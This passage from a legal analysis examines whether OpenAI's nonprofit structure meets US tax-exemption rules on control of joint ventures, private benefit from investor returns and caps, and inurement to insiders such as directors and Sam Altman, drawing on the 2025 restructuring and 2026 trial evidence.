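Jones treats the 1998 ruling as governing OpenAI's venture with Microsoft and describes majority control as a condition of the exemption. Aprill and colleagues concluded that the 2004 ruling did not bind either of OpenAI's two main for-profit entities, because one was a limited partnership, whereas the university's venture was a limited liability company, and the other had chosen to be taxed as a corporation.

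The answer depends on attribution, which means legally treating one organization's acts as another's. In *Butler v. Commissioner* (1961), a partner had lent money to a partnership that could not repay it. The court let him deduct the loss as a business bad debt because, as a partner, he was himself in business. The IRS took from this case the principle that a partnership's acts count as its partners', and in 1998 it applied that principle to charities.

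In *Moline Properties v. Commissioner* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a corporation is a separate taxpayer even if one person owns all its shares, as long as it has a business purpose or carries on a business. In internal memoranda from the 1980s, IRS lawyers accepted that a subsidiary's acts are not normally attributed to its charitable parent, even if the parent owns the shares and chooses the directors. The lawyers would attribute the acts to the parent only on strong evidence that the subsidiary was really its arm or agent, for example because the parent ran the subsidiary's daily affairs.

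The tax treatment therefore changed from one level of OpenAI's structure to the next:

```
OpenAI's nonprofit
      |
      |  wholly owns
      v
Management company ....... no separate tax existence;
      |                    its acts are the nonprofit's
      |  general partner
      v
Limited partnership ...... partnership; its acts
      |                    count as the nonprofit's
      |  majority owner
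      v
Operating company ........ corporation for tax purposes;
(Microsoft owns a          its acts are normally its own
minority stake)
```

Aprill and colleagues are right that the joint venture rules applied to the operating company, which sold the models and had Microsoft as an owner. Their reason for excluding the limited partnership is weaker. The 1998 principle covers partnerships in general, and Plumstead's venture was a limited partnership. They also cite the St. David's case as favorable precedent for the limited partnership. Jones is therefore right that the rules applied to the partnership too, but the partnership mainly held an interest in the operating company.

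To apply the rules to the operating company, the IRS would have to show that the nonprofit ran it as an arm of itself. The IRS's best evidence would be the management company's legal authority over the business. But that authority is different from running the business every day, which Altman and the company's staff did. If the IRS succeeded, the 1998 ruling would fit OpenAI better than the 2004 one, because OpenAI had moved almost all its work into the venture.

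Whether the company's acts counted as the nonprofit's own could decide whether the events of November 2023 endangered the exemption. If the acts did count, the nonprofit could have lost its exemption by losing control of the company. Otherwise, the nonprofit was a shareholder that could not get the outcome it wanted, and federal tax law lets a charity own shares in companies it does not control.

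Since October 2025, the rules have had even less bearing on OpenAI. OpenAI Group PBC is a corporation under state law and cannot choose to be taxed as a partnership. The joint venture rulings therefore do not require the OpenAI Foundation to control it, unless the Foundation runs the company as its arm. The Foundation's duty to keep control now comes mainly from agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Supporters of the tax rules can credit them with shaping the 2019 structure, but not with preserving the Foundation's control in 2025.

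Control still matters somewhat under federal tax law. The rule against private benefit applies to every section 501(c)(3) organization, so the Foundation could not let investors use its voting rights for their own ends. The Foundation also cannot count safety oversight among its charitable activities unless it actually oversees safety.

### The failed dismissal of Sam Altman

The directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 were concerned that his lack of transparency kept them from overseeing the company, according to Aprill and colleagues. In 1998, the IRS had similarly objected that the second hospital's directors would rely on executives tied to the chain.

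Microsoft quickly offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, and it also made offers to staff who threatened to resign. Jones writes that Microsoft "engineered" Altman's return. Afterwards, Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer at the nonprofit's board meetings. Of the independent directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The comparison with the hospital cases partly favors OpenAI. Redlands signed away control from the start, through equal voting and a long management contract, but OpenAI made no such concession. Many charities also depend on people they cannot easily replace. A hospital board would probably give in if nearly all its surgeons threatened to leave, but few people would conclude that the surgeons legally controlled the hospital.

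Unlike ordinary employees, many of OpenAI's staff had a financial interest in the venture, and its largest outside investor had offered the staff jobs. The Tax Court had included informal control in its test, and the judges in the St. David's case had doubted the value of a right the charity might not be able to use. The right to dismiss Altman turned out to be one that OpenAI's charity could not use effectively.

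The episode is strong evidence that the board could not replace Altman over the opposition of Microsoft and the staff. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft controlled the charity's work, because the joint venture cases concern continuing authority over operations, and the episode does not show that Microsoft decided which models OpenAI built or when it released them. A court would probably want more evidence than the board losing one confrontation before finding that the nonprofit had ceded control.

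### Control since the 2025 restructuring

According to Not for Private Gain's *November update*, only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group PBC's directors, but its right to remove them is not exclusive. Others, presumably the other shareholders, may therefore be able to remove a director, though the Foundation would choose the replacement. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create other shares that carry votes for directors.

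Most of the people who exercise these powers sit on both boards. In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Zico Kolter, the chair of its safety committee, were also directors of the company. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Parent organizations often put their directors on a subsidiary's board, and the joint venture rulings do not forbid it. But directors who approve a product for the company may be reluctant to challenge it on behalf of the charity. The overlap also makes it somewhat easier to argue that the company is an arm of the Foundation.

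In July, OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both executives' companies are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not for Private Gain (2026). By contrast, the charity that the IRS approved in 1998 planned to appoint people who did no business with its hospital.

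The agreements with the attorneys general required the OpenAI Foundation to have a second director by late October 2026 who served only on its board. The Foundation met this requirement about seven weeks early, on 9 September, when it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, attends the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer.

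OpenAI had originally said that an existing Foundation director would leave the company's board and serve only on the Foundation's. Appointing a newcomer satisfied the agreements without reducing the number of shared directors. If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve on the company's board.

Christiano does at least seem willing to disagree with management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years and said that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices.

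The safety committee's record is the best evidence that the Foundation has some effective control. Kolter testified that, besides its two formal requests for delays, the committee had held up other models by asking for more information. Under the joint venture cases, product decisions like these matter more than who holds a particular job. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays lasted or what they cost, and a short delay that management would have accepted anyway is weak evidence of control.

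The committee also depends on the company it oversees. Its members work part-time, Not for Private Gain could identify no dedicated staff, and the company must supply the resources the Foundation reasonably needs. Without its own experts, the committee may learn about a dangerous model only when the company's managers choose to mention it.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not for Private Gain describes this as a worrying departure from the restructuring agreements. The description helps the Foundation for tax purposes, because a parent that mostly makes grants is less likely to be running its subsidiary as an arm of itself. The Foundation can stay separate and still have real control if it chooses good directors, insists on full information and stops unsafe releases,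 without managing the company's sales or staff.

A public offering would not by itself remove these powers. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June, it said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). *Not for Private Gain* calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's appointment rights and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

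The effect of public trading on practical control is harder to predict. In 2023 the board's action put a planned sale of staff shares at risk. Once the shares trade publicly, staff could sell without waiting for the company to arrange a sale, so they might have less reason to fear a dispute. But the share price could fall within minutes if the Foundation overruled management, and the directors would face pressure from many more shareholders.

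### Evidence that would settle the dispute

OpenAI's tax elections since 2019 would show when each of its businesses was taxed as a partnership or a corporation. The IRS could clear up the remaining legal uncertainty by ruling on a charity whose wholly owned management company runs a subsidiary taxed as a corporation.

The most useful documents on the present structure are the contract that gives the safety committee its approval rights and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant terms of the contract. If the company offered shares to the public, it would also have to explain in its prospectus who can elect and remove its directors.

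Documents can establish that the Foundation has legal control, but only a serious disagreement will show whether it has effective control. The clearest proof would be if the Foundation held back a major model for months, or replaced the chief executive, against the wishes of management and investors, and its decision lasted.

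## Whether investors' returns amount to forbidden private benefit

A charity that fully controls its venture can still lose its exemption if the venture benefits private persons too much. An IRS guide interprets the regulation's requirement that a charity serve "a public rather than a private interest" to mean that its work must benefit the public in a way that distinguishes it from a business serving shareholders. Because Microsoft is an outside investor, a challenge to its profits would have to rest on this limit on private benefit rather than on the ban on private inurement.

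### When a private benefit is incidental

Nearly every charity benefits some private parties. A new university raises the value of nearby houses, and a hospital gives surgeons a place to earn a living. The law allows such benefits if they are incidental, which IRS lawyers, in internal memoranda from the 1970s onward, divided into two requirements. The benefit must be qualitatively incidental, meaning that the charity could not achieve the public good without also producing it. It must also be quantitatively incidental, meaning that it is small compared with the public good the activity achieves.

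In Revenue Ruling 70-186, the IRS approved an exemption for a group that maintained a lake for public recreation, partly with money from people who owned land on the shore. The work presumably made their land more valuable, but the IRS allowed this because the group could not maintain the lake without benefiting them. In Revenue Ruling 76-152, it denied exemption to a gallery like the one in the regulation's museum example, and called the artists' 90% share of sales proceeds substantial by any measure. The gallery's patrons could also have taught the public about modern art without selling any.

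The IRS compares private gain with the public good, not with the charity's budget, so it can allow a very large private gain if the public good is larger. It has no formula for this comparison.

In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court applied the rule to people outside the charity. The academy trained campaign workers with Republican money, and its known graduates went to work for Republican candidates or organizations. The court rejected the academy's argument that only insiders could receive a forbidden benefit. It accepted the students as proper beneficiaries but held that the academy also served their future employers, and that this secondary benefit was more than incidental. In a hybrid AI lab, the users correspond to the students and the investors to the Republican employers.

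The decision in *est of Hawaii* is less favorable to investors because reasonable fees were not enough to qualify the nonprofit for exemption. The Tax Court asked whether the for-profit companies benefited substantially from how the whole enterprise ran. The companies owned the training program, set the tuition and supplied the trainers, so the nonprofit was in effect their local franchise. In 2008, the IRS added examples of private benefit to its regulation, including a similar arrangement in which it also treated the fairness of the payments as irrelevant.

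### Investors who pay their way

If a bank lends a hospital $10 million at the market rate, nobody treats the interest as a private benefit, because the bank has supplied something of equal value. By the same reasoning, an investor's return is a private benefit only to the extent that it exceeds the market return for the same risk. Jones complains that OpenAI's investors may have sacrificed no more profit than they would have at an ordinary start-up, but under this approach that would count in OpenAI's favor.

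In *United Cancer Council v. Commissioner* (1999), a struggling charity had hired a fundraising firm that raised about $29 million over five years, of which about $26.5 million went to fundraising costs. The appeals court rejected a finding of private inurement because the firm was an outsider that had negotiated its terms. But the court sent the case back for a decision on private benefit, suggesting that a board that carelessly lets an outsider take nearly everything might be serving a private interest. The parties then settled.

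IRS lawyers went further in a 1991 memorandum about hospitals that had sold the future profits of existing departments to partnerships that included the hospitals' doctors. The lawyers thought the hospitals would lose their exemption even if the price was fair, because the sales created no new clinics or treatments and served mainly to keep the doctors loyal.

A fair price is therefore necessary but may not be enough. Investors' returns are easiest to defend when their money pays for charitable work that the charity could not have financed more cheaply. The IRS may be less demanding about joint ventures. Jones points out that under the 1998 hospital ruling a charity need only prove that sharing profits would "better serve" the public, not that it is indispensable.

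### How much OpenAI's investors could earn

An investor who put $10 million into the capped-profit company's first round could receive up to 100 times that, or $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits would otherwise have reached $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would have gone to the charity. In their 2019 announcement, which Aprill and colleagues quote, OpenAI's founders predicted that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe investors and staff.

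Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Jones's figure of $1.3 trillion for Microsoft depends on counting the whole investment as first-round money.

The best evidence of the real limit is a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to its board in January 2023, which Musk's lawyers produced at the 2026 trial. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that the memo gave Microsoft a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion, about seven times its investment. Mathews and Kahn (2023) had found the same figure in deal documents, as the most that Microsoft could make. Jones's figure is therefore about 14 times too high. Even the 2019 investment cannot have had the 100-times cap, because $1 billion at that multiple would have exceeded the whole target.

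The 100-times cap seems to have applied to little money. According to a June 2019 OpenAI memo that GeekWire found in court records, Microsoft accounted for 85% of the limited partners' contributions. The other limited partners therefore contributed about $176 million, on which a 100-times return would be about $17.6 billion.

Microsoft's limit, however, would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by another 20% a year until Microsoft had received the full amount. Four 20% increases would bring the limit to about $191 billion, and fifteen would bring it to $1.4 trillion, above even Jones's figure, if OpenAI paid nothing in the meantime.

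David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, explained that OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion before everyone reached their targets. The charity had a target too, because in 2019 it had transferred assets to the company for a capped stake, at a price that OpenAI says was based on an independent valuation. Schizer valued the charity's intellectual property at $60.8 million and put the charity's target at $6.08 billion, 100 times as much. The charity would also receive everything beyond the $275 billion.

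The table shows the charity's total on these terms. It leaves out anyone who invested after 2023, and the last column assumes all the targets rose by 20% five times before OpenAI paid anyone.

| Total paid to all holders | Charity's part without increases | Charity's part after five increases |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $231 billion | At most $15 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $331 billion |
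| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.3 trillion |

### Whether the caps restrained anything

In a July 2019 email, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap on investors' returns was "larger than 90% of public companies" and was neither very constraining nor very altruistic. She expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling cloud computing if OpenAI succeeded, and the caps did not limit those sales. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's lawyer reminded Musk on the stand of his testimony that a capped venture could honor the nonprofit's commitments, Musk replied that "it depends on how high the cap is".

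The annual increases are better evidence than either opinion. Investors in risky start-ups often aim for returns of 20% a year or more, so a limit that grows at that rate lets them earn roughly what they hoped for, however long they wait. Schizer testified that the increases would come out of the charity's residual share. In the $500 billion case, five annual increases would cut the charity's share from 46% of the total to at most 3%.

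OpenAI's growth is the main evidence that the caps mattered. The January 2023 deal valued the company at close to $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023), so payouts of $275 billion must have looked remote. Less than three years later, after the restructuring removed the caps, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion. One 20% increase would have raised Microsoft's target to only about $110 billion. Investors' expected profits had become large enough for a cap to cost them real money, so Jones's description, "theoretical, at best", fits 2019 much better than 2025.

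The caps did little for the public if OpenAI was moderately successful, and the increases weakened them further if it was slow to pay investors. But OpenAI's founders had designed the caps for the case where AGI produced trillions of dollars in profit, and in that case they did a great deal for the public. The height of the caps is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith.

### The capped company under the two-part test

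The case that investors' returns were a necessary by-product is fairly strong. Donors had given OpenAI only about 1% of what Microsoft invested. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that nobody else was willing to sponsor the lab when his company took the risk, and that Microsoft's return could have been zero.

The internal messages are less helpful to OpenAI. In February 2021, while negotiating a new investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and offered to move significantly from the proposed terms. In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, the most cited goal inside the company was $100 million in revenue, which Altman said would unlock Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI maintains that it negotiated everything with Microsoft at arm's length. A lab that needs billions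 of dollars will naturally try to please a company that can provide them, but a court could also read these messages as evidence that Microsoft's profit had become an aim in itself.

Schizer focused on the size of the returns. Microsoft's target return was 15 times the charity's, and he asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Microsoft put in more than 200 times the $60.8 million recorded as the value of the charity's intellectual property, and the charity's multiple of 100 was far better than Microsoft's seven. The objection works only if $60.8 million was much too low a value for what the charity contributed.

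Schizer also testified that the charity gave up significant value in the 2023 deal without adequately evaluating what it got in return, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Coates, testifying for OpenAI, answered that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, Local News Matters reported. Neither criticism establishes what a fair deal would have been.

The IRS would face another obstacle because OpenAI's operating company was taxed as a corporation. The agency would have to challenge something the charity itself did, such as approving the 2023 terms, rather than the company's payments to investors.

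The capped company would probably have passed the private benefit test. Its investors paid for computing that gifts could not cover, and their contracts left most of the largest gains to the charity. The 20% increases in the cap are the hardest term to defend, because no public evidence shows that the charity had to grant them.

### Ordinary shares since 2025

Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes the May 2025 announcement in which OpenAI explained why it was dropping the caps. OpenAI wrote that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. This explanation is incomplete, because if competition keeps profits moderate, the caps would never take effect and investors would lose nothing by keeping them. OpenAI's other explanation, that employees and investors wanted equity that was easy to understand, is more convincing, but simplicity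 alone would not explain removing every limit on what they could earn.

Private holders now own 74% of the company, however much it earns, except for any shares the Foundation obtains through its warrant. If the company eventually paid out $5 trillion, they would receive $3.7 trillion. Under the 2023 terms, they would have received between about $270 billion and $670 billion, depending on the increases. The public benefit would have to be enormous for $3.7 trillion to be small by comparison.

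But the two-part test may not apply to those profits. A university endowment that owns shares in Apple does not confer a private benefit on Apple's other shareholders, whose returns come from the company. Hemel testified for OpenAI that 92 of the 100 largest American charities have for-profit subsidiaries. The figure shows that the structure is common, but not how many of those subsidiaries have outside investors, since a charity can own all of its subsidiary.

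Unlike an endowment, the Foundation controls the company. If it used its votes to raise the share price in ways that compromised safety, it would itself be serving the other shareholders. Letting a successful company pay dividends would not by itself amount to forbidden private benefit.

Lifting the caps was also the charity's own decision, and it affected old and new investors differently. Ordinary shares could attract new money to pay for research. Microsoft had already invested its $13 billion, so lifting its cap did not directly fund any computing, and the exchange looks somewhat like the hospitals' sales to their doctors. OpenAI's best answer is that it needed Microsoft's consent. The 2019 partnership agreement gave Microsoft an effective veto over changes in structure, and Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the veto covered the 2025 restructuring. If new investors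 insisted on ordinary shares, the charity could not satisfy them without giving Microsoft terms it would accept.

The new shares probably comply with the private benefit rule as long as the charity received fair value for its old rights. The rule can bar a charity from selling too cheaply or operating for its investors' benefit, but it doesn't cap what investors may earn from AI.

The Musk trial did not settle the question because the judge dismissed Musk's claims as filed too late, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for OpenAI. A revenue ruling could establish whether a market return to an outside investor counts as a private benefit, and whether a charity may improve the terms of an investment after it has spent the money.

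The facts about OpenAI would have to come from the full partnership agreements, including each holder's multiple and place in the order of payment, and from the nonprofit board's records of the 2023 and 2025 negotiations. Those records should show whether the board looked for cheaper capital. If another investor offered the same billions in 2023 without the 20% annual increases, that part of Microsoft's return was not necessary to OpenAI's mission.

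## Whether insiders share in the charity's earnings

Microsoft's profits are lawful if the public gains enough from what its money pays for. But a charity that passes earnings to its own insiders, except as fair payment for what they provide, breaks the ban on private inurement however much good it does.

### What counts as inurement

Under section 501(c)(3), "no part of the net earnings" of a charity may go to a private shareholder or individual. The words "no part" set no minimum, so in principle a charity could lose its exemption over a small gift to one director. Courts also read "net earnings" to include more than profit, counting money that a charity spends on anything beyond its ordinary and necessary expenses. Since 2008, however, an IRS regulation has required the agency to weigh the size of such a benefit against the charity's work before revoking an exemption, and a penalty tax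 on the individual is more likely than revocation.

Inurement requires an insider, and a person can be one without holding office. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, formally resigned from running the church in 1966, but in *Church of Scientology of California v. Commissioner* (1987), an appeals court found that he still controlled its money. The church paid him and his family salaries, royalties and living expenses aboard a ship, and he had millions of dollars of church funds at his disposal through a trust and a sham corporation. The court upheld the loss of exemption on this ground and did not need to consider the IRS's other objections.

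The fundraising firm in *United Cancer Council* had power through a five-year contract that made it the charity's only professional fundraiser and part owner of the donor list. The Tax Court thought this made the firm an insider, but Judge Richard Posner, writing for the appeals court, reasoned that a charity does not give up control of itself by making a bad deal with an outsider. Posner's test depends on who actually controls the charity, regardless of title, so an employee or even a nominal outsider could count as an insider.

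Reasonable pay is not inurement, because the charity receives work of equal value. Courts usually judge pay against what similar organizations, including taxable companies, pay for similar work. An AI charity may therefore match what Google pays its researchers. Courts are more suspicious of uncapped pay that rises with a charity's income. In *People of God Community v. Commissioner* (1980), a church paid its ministers a percentage of its receipts with no upper limit, and the Tax Court held that this was inurement.

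### Who is an insider at OpenAI

The nonprofit's directors are plainly insiders. On the 2024 Form 990, OpenAI reported that eight outside directors received between $53,494 and $143,702 each, all from related companies, for about five hours a week. Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000, or roughly $540 an hour. Most charities pay their directors nothing, but the fees alone would be weak evidence that insiders share in the charity's earnings. Large listed companies often pay their directors twice as much, and these directors were overseeing a business that investors valued at $157 billion in October 2024.

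Altman is an insider as a director and chief executive. His reported pay for 2024 was $65,638, plus about $48,000 in other compensation, which is far below the market rate for his job. Any case against him has to be based on equity or on his outside investments.

The founders' stakes are a harder case. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sat on the nonprofit's board when it created the company in 2019, and both left the board in November 2023. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cites a Reuters report from the Musk trial that put Brockman's stake in OpenAI at nearly $30 billion, or about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation.

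Founders of successful technology companies often own a larger percentage than that. But Brockman helped run a charity that supplied the company's original technology, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the charity got fair value for the stakes it let its founders have. The timing of the grants favors the founders, because tax law generally judges pay by what people knew when they agreed to it, and in 2019 nobody could be sure OpenAI would ever make a profit.

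OpenAI also reported, without naming them, that three people on its 2024 list of officers, directors and former directors took part in an equity plan. Apart from Altman, only Brockman, Sutskever and Chris Clark, the nonprofit's treasurer and secretary, received staff pay, so they are the most likely participants. The plan granted profits interests, which are claims on a partnership's future gains, so a holder would have received nothing if OpenAI had closed on the day of the grant.

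Profits interests are therefore a careful way to pay an insider, since they give the insider no share of existing value. They were also capped until the 2025 restructuring. If an insider exchanged capped units for shares worth more than the units, the IRS could reasonably ask what the charity received for the difference. Challenging such an exchange seems more promising than challenging the original grants, because by 2025 everyone knew that the company was very valuable.

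Most other employees are not insiders, even if their shares have made them rich. In a 1969 ruling, the IRS let a charitable hospital pay a radiologist a percentage of his department's receipts, partly because he had no control over the hospital. IRS lawyers argued in the 1980s that everyone who worked for a charity was an insider, but the agency now asks who has substantial influence. OpenAI's staff arguably had such influence in November 2023, when their threat to resign helped reverse the board's decision. But being able to resign together does not give several hundred people shared power to direct the charity's money, and no court has treated a whole workforce as an insider.

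Microsoft resembles the fundraising firm. It was a stranger to OpenAI in 2019, but it later supplied most of OpenAI's capital and had a veto over changes in OpenAI's structure. The IRS could argue that Microsoft was no longer a stranger by the time of the 2021 and 2023 deals. The main evidence against this argument is that Microsoft chose none of the nonprofit's directors and reportedly learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did, when a company that controlled the charity would have known earlier.

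### The Midas Project's allegations

In 2024, before the Midas Project's complaint about insiders at OpenAI, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California to investigate the nonprofit. It argued that OpenAI's deals with companies in which Altman held shares raised questions of "improper inurement" (*California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*).

In a July 2025 complaint to the IRS, the Midas Project argued that Altman was on both sides of the restructuring because he sat on the board of the nonprofit that had to approve the new terms and might receive equity worth billions of dollars under them (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman's Alleged Tax Law Violations*). The group also listed his holdings in companies that work with OpenAI, including Reddit, the payments company Stripe and the chipmaker Rain AI. The Shib Daily adds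 the fusion company Helion and the biotechnology company Retro Bio.

The group then turned to three other directors and to OpenAI's grants. It objected to NextGenAI, a $50 million program that funds research at hospitals and colleges and, according to the complaint, requires them to use OpenAI's tools. It also objected to grants made as credits for OpenAI's products, The Shib Daily reported.

| Subject | What is documented | What critics infer |
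|---|---|---|
| Altman's equity | OpenAI said in July 2025 that he had no direct equity and that it had made no decision about granting any | That he would gain billions from the restructuring |
| Altman's outside holdings | He invested $375 million in Helion in 2021 | That OpenAI's decisions favor companies he owns |
| Bret Taylor | He runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | That Sierra benefits from his position |
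| Adam D'Angelo | He runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer | That Quora benefits from his position |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-center fund | That OpenAI's growth decisions enrich the fund |
| Grants | NextGenAI began in 2025; every grant listed for 2024 was in cash | That charitable money subsidizes the company's customers |

The prediction about Altman's equity has not come true so far. He reportedly received no shares in the restructuring three months later. But OpenAI's denial covered only "direct" equity, so it does not rule out an interest held through an investment fund.

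The directors do have business ties, but the Midas Project would need evidence that Sierra or Quora paid less than other customers or got something other customers could not. Its account of Altman's investments is also partly guesswork. The group helped compile The OpenAI Files, an online collection of disclosures, lawsuits and news reports. The compilers called their list of his investments a best guess, according to *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*.

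The allegation about grants depends on who paid. A taxable company may give away its product to attract customers, as software companies often do with universities. If the charity paid, the arrangement would look more like a subsidy to the company. A small grant from 2024 shows how even a cash grant could have this effect. The nonprofit gave Khan Academy $100,000 to bring its tutoring program, Khanmigo, to school districts, and Khanmigo runs on OpenAI's models. The grant has an obvious educational purpose, and any revenue that came back to OpenAI must have been trivial. The question will matter more with grants of about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and far larger ones planned. The issue is mainly private benefit to the company, and becomes inurement only if insiders share in the gain.

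OpenAI addresses this question most fully on its tax return, where it reported that the nonprofit made no excess benefit transactions in 2024 and had no business dealings with its directors, founders or companies they controlled. It counted eight of its nine directors as independent. Directors and officers must disclose their conflicts every year, and an audit committee of independent directors oversees the conflict-of-interest policy. These are OpenAI's own statements, and the one about business dealings covers only the nonprofit, not the company that does business with Sierra and Quora.

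### What the directors hold in 2026

Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the Foundation's ten directors in early September 2026, before Paul Christiano joined. The six are Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi and the two bank executives who joined in July. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company's board decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence. OpenAI has not published its conflict-of-interest policy.

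The most serious new evidence concerns Helion. Berber Jin and Kate Clark of the Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* (2026) that Altman, one of Helion's largest investors, had asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for the company, which had fallen behind on its promises and was running short of cash. The House Oversight Committee took up the report in May. According to the committee's letter, Altman proposed an investment of about $500 million that would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Some employees avoided an internal chat about the deal because they feared their words would end up in court.

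The committee also noted a disclosure at the Musk trial that Brockman owns stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Brockman is no longer a director, but he is still the company's president. He is therefore one of the people best placed to question Altman's deals, and he may profit from them. According to news reports cited in the letter, the board knew too little about Altman's investments in 2023 to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's contracts. The new board set up its audit committee partly to solve that problem.

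The transaction was only a proposal, and Altman's interest in Helion was already known. Still, the episode shows that the conflict of interest is real. OpenAI would have a stronger case if independent directors examined the price and Altman took no part in the decision.

### Why a gain through another company is harder to reach

If the nonprofit paid a director $10 million for nothing, the IRS would have to prove little beyond the payment to show inurement. Inurement can be nearly as easy to prove when the charity itself sells property to a director's company. In *Anclote Psychiatric Center v. Commissioner* (1998), a charity sold its hospital to a company that its own directors had formed. The Tax Court found that the price was below market value and that the charity had lost its exemption through inurement.

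OpenAI's dealings involve an additional company, OpenAI Group PBC. If it overpaid a supplier by $100 million and a director of the Foundation owned 10% of the supplier, the director would gain up to $10 million, and the Foundation, which owns 26% of the company, would bear about $26 million of the loss. To call this inurement, the IRS would have to prove that the price was too high and that money belonging to a taxable corporation was in substance the charity's. The court could disregard Hubbard's corporation because it was a sham, but OpenAI Group PBC is a real business with its own investors.

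If the price is fair, the case fails. A contract at market rates could still make a director very rich, because having OpenAI as a customer makes it easier for a young company to raise money. But the charity has lost nothing, and none of its earnings have reached the director.

The Helion proposal shows how far the insider's gain can exceed the charity's loss. At a $35 billion valuation, $500 million would buy about 1.4% of the company. If Helion was worth no more than its old valuation, that stake would be worth around $90 million, and OpenAI would have overpaid by about $410 million. The Foundation's share of the loss would be a little over $100 million. The paper value of every existing investor's shares would have risen about sixfold. Most of that increase would come from the new valuation rather than OpenAI's cash, so it would be hard to describe as the charity's earnings. If fusion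 power was closer to success than the old valuation implied, OpenAI may not have overpaid at all.

This gap supports Jones's view of the law more than the Midas Project's. A rule about a charity's earnings works well when the charity holds the money and makes the deals. In a hybrid AI lab, the company does both, and a director can have a serious conflict of interest without any inurement.

### Records that would settle the point

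A public stock offering would produce much of the missing evidence. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expects closer scrutiny of OpenAI's related-party deals and Altman's investments. OpenAI's June filing was confidential, but the company would have to publish a version of it before selling shares. Securities rules generally require a company to disclose its directors' shareholdings and any deal above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest.

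Disclosure would show who profits from OpenAI's contracts but not whether the prices were fair. To judge fairness, an investigator would need to compare the terms OpenAI gave Sierra, Quora and Helion with those it gave unconnected companies, and find out who took part in each decision. The House Oversight Committee asked for OpenAI's conflict policies and all audit committee records, which might show who took part.

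For the founders, the decisive records are those showing when they received their original grants, how those grants were valued, and at what rate OpenAI exchanged their capped units for shares in 2025. If insiders received a better rate than the charity did for its own capped interest, the IRS would have its clearest case of inurement.

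## Penalty taxes on excess benefits to insiders

Until 1996, the IRS could respond to an insider's gain from a public charity only by revoking the charity's exemption. Tax Notes (1995) explained that the agency was reluctant to revoke an exemption because doing so could hurt the people the charity served and leave those who had profited untouched. Cerny and Livingston, in *IRS Intermediate Sanctions*, added that revocation could devastate a charity that relied on deductible gifts or tax-exempt borrowing.

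In 1993, the IRS commissioner asked Congress for a milder penalty than revoking an organization's tax exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026). Congress responded with section 4958 of the tax code, which taxes insiders who receive excess benefits and managers who knowingly approve them. The IRS may still revoke the exemption, but the House committee behind the law expected it to do so only when an organization no longer operated as a charity.

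### Who owes the tax

Section 4958 applies to deals between a public charity and a disqualified person. The IRS's *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, a manual for the agency's examiners, sets out who counts as disqualified. Voting directors, chief executives and finance chiefs always do. For other people, the IRS weighs evidence of their influence over the charity, such as having founded it or managing a substantial part of its activities or assets. Close relatives of a disqualified person also count, as does any corporation in which disqualified persons together hold more than 35% of the votes.

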